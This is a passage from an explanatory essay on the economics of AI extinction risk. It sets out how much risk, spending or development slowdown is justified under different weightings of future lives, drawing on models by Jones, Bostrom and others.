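| 0 | 94% | 7.9% |
| 10^10 | 92% | 3.8% |
| 10^12 | 32% | 0.07% |
| 10^14 | 0.5% | 0.0007% |
| 10^24 | 5 × 10^-11 % | 7 × 10^-14 % |

The tolerated risk falls because ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually make people so rich that more wealth would hardly matter. AI greatly benefits only the generations that live before then, while extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. Jones reaches the same conclusion by lowering the discount rate towards zero, which brings the tolerated risk down to zero too.

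The result reverses if AI also lowers the death rate. With very little discounting, halving the death rate makes a risk of up to about 91% worth taking, even when γ is 3. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so the population grows faster forever when fewer people die. To show that this assumption isn't important, he gives a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year and lives that double in length. The total number of years lived then doubles, so a risk of up to 50% is worth taking, however many people are still to come. As with Bostrom's model, this depends on there being room for the larger population.

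Jones also mentions that his approach treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of people, the equivalence Bostrom's critic attacked. He thinks someone who sees extinction as worse than his approach does might accept less risk.

Houlden's forum post *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) extended the model to pauses. He later reported that an error in his code had made it return a locally best pause instead of the best one overall, and that some pauses are worthwhile under the corrected code. Because of the error, readers of the original table could have concluded that pausing was pointless.

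### Spending to make AI safer

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks how much to pay for a lower risk if AI is coming anyway. He starts with the $10 million that American agencies typically use as the value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of national income when facing a 0.3% risk of death.

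His baseline model assumes a one-time extinction risk of 1% in ten years' time. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and giving up a whole year's income would eliminate half of the removable part. If only people now alive count, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of national income every year for the decade. Across ten million runs with different inputs, the best spending level averages 8.1%. About two-thirds of the runs justify spending at least 1%, and a third justify spending nothing, usually because the risk is very low or money does little to reduce it.

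Jones then adds future people equal in number to the present population, which raises the baseline to 29.5%. The same equation gives the following shares for other values of N.

| Future lives (N) | Share of income to spend each year (recalculated) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16% |
| 10^10 | 31% |
| 10^12 | 70% |
| 10^14 | 93% |
| 10^24 | over 99.999% |

The bottom rows illustrate a problem with the longtermist argument that Shulman and Thornley (2024) raise in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* They conclude that democratic governments can't base policy on the argument because it would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation for small reductions in risk. They argue that governments don't need it, since standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They would also add whatever citizens are willing to pay for altruistic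 reasons. One critic replied that governments could use both kinds of argument, because many moral views treat the permanent end of humanity as especially bad without demanding unlimited sacrifice.

The standard analysis can justify large spending on a programme with a measurable effect. At $10 million per life, cutting the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $3.4 trillion to the 340 million people in the United States alone. A cut of a millionth of a percentage point, the figure Bostrom uses, is worth about $34 million (both recalculated). The asteroid-deflection system discussed earlier costs $5 million for each present life it saves, so it passes the $10 million test if a government counts everyone on Earth but fails badly if it counts only Americans. The decision to include foreigners therefore matters for such a programme even when future generations are left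 out.

The value of N can still change the decision when the risk is low. If the extinction risk in Jones's baseline were 0.1% instead of 1%, the best amount to spend would be nothing at N = 0 and would become positive once N rose above about four billion, which is less than half of today's population and far below any published estimate. At N = 10^10, it would be about 6% of income (recalculated).

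### A slowdown of a year or two

In his post, Häggström also criticised Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, for insisting in an earlier essay that AI development had to push forward. In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the industry to coordinate the pace of its progress. Suppose such an effort delayed superintelligence by two years. The table uses the earlier delay formula to show how far AI risk would have to fall to justify that delay, counting each death during it as one lost life.

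| Future lives (N) | Cut in AI risk needed, no other extinction risk (recalculated) | The same, with 0.1% a year from other sources |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 percentage points | 1.7 |
| 10^10 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 10^12 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 10^14 | 0.0001 | 0.2 |
| 10^24 | 0.0000002 | 0.2 |

If the risk starts at 10% and two years of extra research cut it by a tenth each year, it falls to 8.1%. That 1.9-point reduction makes the slowdown worthwhile at every N in the table. If research cuts the risk by only a twentieth each year, the reduction is just under one point, and the slowdown is worthwhile only once N is above four to eight billion. It is not worthwhile at N = 0. Every published estimate of N exceeds that threshold, so N changes the verdict only for people who give future lives little or no weight. Disagreements about space settlement don't affect it.

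For someone who counts only existing people, valuing each death as the loss of 1,400 years can greatly raise or slightly lower the risk reduction needed to justify a delay, depending on the death rate. In Bostrom's timing model, which uses a death rate of 2.5%, a two-year delay has to cut a 10% risk by about 4.5 points. With the actual death rate of 0.75%, it has to cut the risk by about 1.2 points (both figures recalculated). If the risk falls by a tenth a year, such a person could therefore support the delay at the actual death rate, but not at the model's.

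The effect of the two years is much harder to estimate. Bostrom thinks that time is most valuable just before deployment. He would rather have a leading company pause and use up its own lead than have a government impose a ban, because the company's pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that leads are now only a few months long, so two years would require rivals to cooperate. If some of them kept going in secret, the slowdown could raise the risk, and it would then fail at every value of N.

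### Reporting a verdict

Anyone publishing a calculation like these can help readers test it by showing the result at N = 0, 10^10, 10^12, 10^14 and 10^24. Zero represents the simplest person-affecting view. The next two values bracket the futures with low birth rates, 10^14 represents a long and stable future on Earth, and 10^24 is the minimum that Greaves and MacAskill propose for all scenarios together. If the verdict changes between two of these values, the author should find the value of N at which it changes and ask whether anyone has a good reason to think N is higher or lower than that.

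The table does this for an AI risk of 5%, the lower of the two median answers in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites. The last two rows use the risks given in the text above.

| Calculation | Verdict at N = 0 | Where it flips (recalculated) | Assumption that decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, only present people live longer | Launch | 2.7 × 10^12 | AI does nothing for future lives |
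| Bostrom, all future people live longer | Launch | Never | There is room for a much larger population |
| Jones, infinite consumption, γ = 1.01 | Use AI | 9 × 10^12 | Extra wealth stays valuable for a long time |
| Jones, infinite consumption, γ = 2 | Use AI | 5.5 × 10^9 | Ordinary growth would soon make people rich enough |
| Jones, lifespans double and births stay the same | Use AI | Never | There is room for twice the population |
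| Spending against a 0.1% AI risk | Spend nothing | 4 × 10^9 | Money can remove half of the risk |
| Two-year slowdown, risk falls by a twentieth a year | Don't slow down | 4 to 8 × 10^9 | AI would prevent every death |

Some flip points are near five billion, below every published estimate, so the only question about N is whether future lives count at all. The rest are in the trillions, between the forecasts that assume low birth rates and those that assume a stable population, so evidence on fertility bears directly on those verdicts. None is near 10^24, and finding one there would be a reason to suspect that some cost or benefit in the model had been left at zero.

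The last column is as important as the flip point. It should show whether AI makes the lives counted in N longer, better or more numerous, removes other dangers to them, or leaves them unchanged. Unless the author specifies which of these the calculation assumes, a reader can't tell whether a larger N should make the verdict more cautious.
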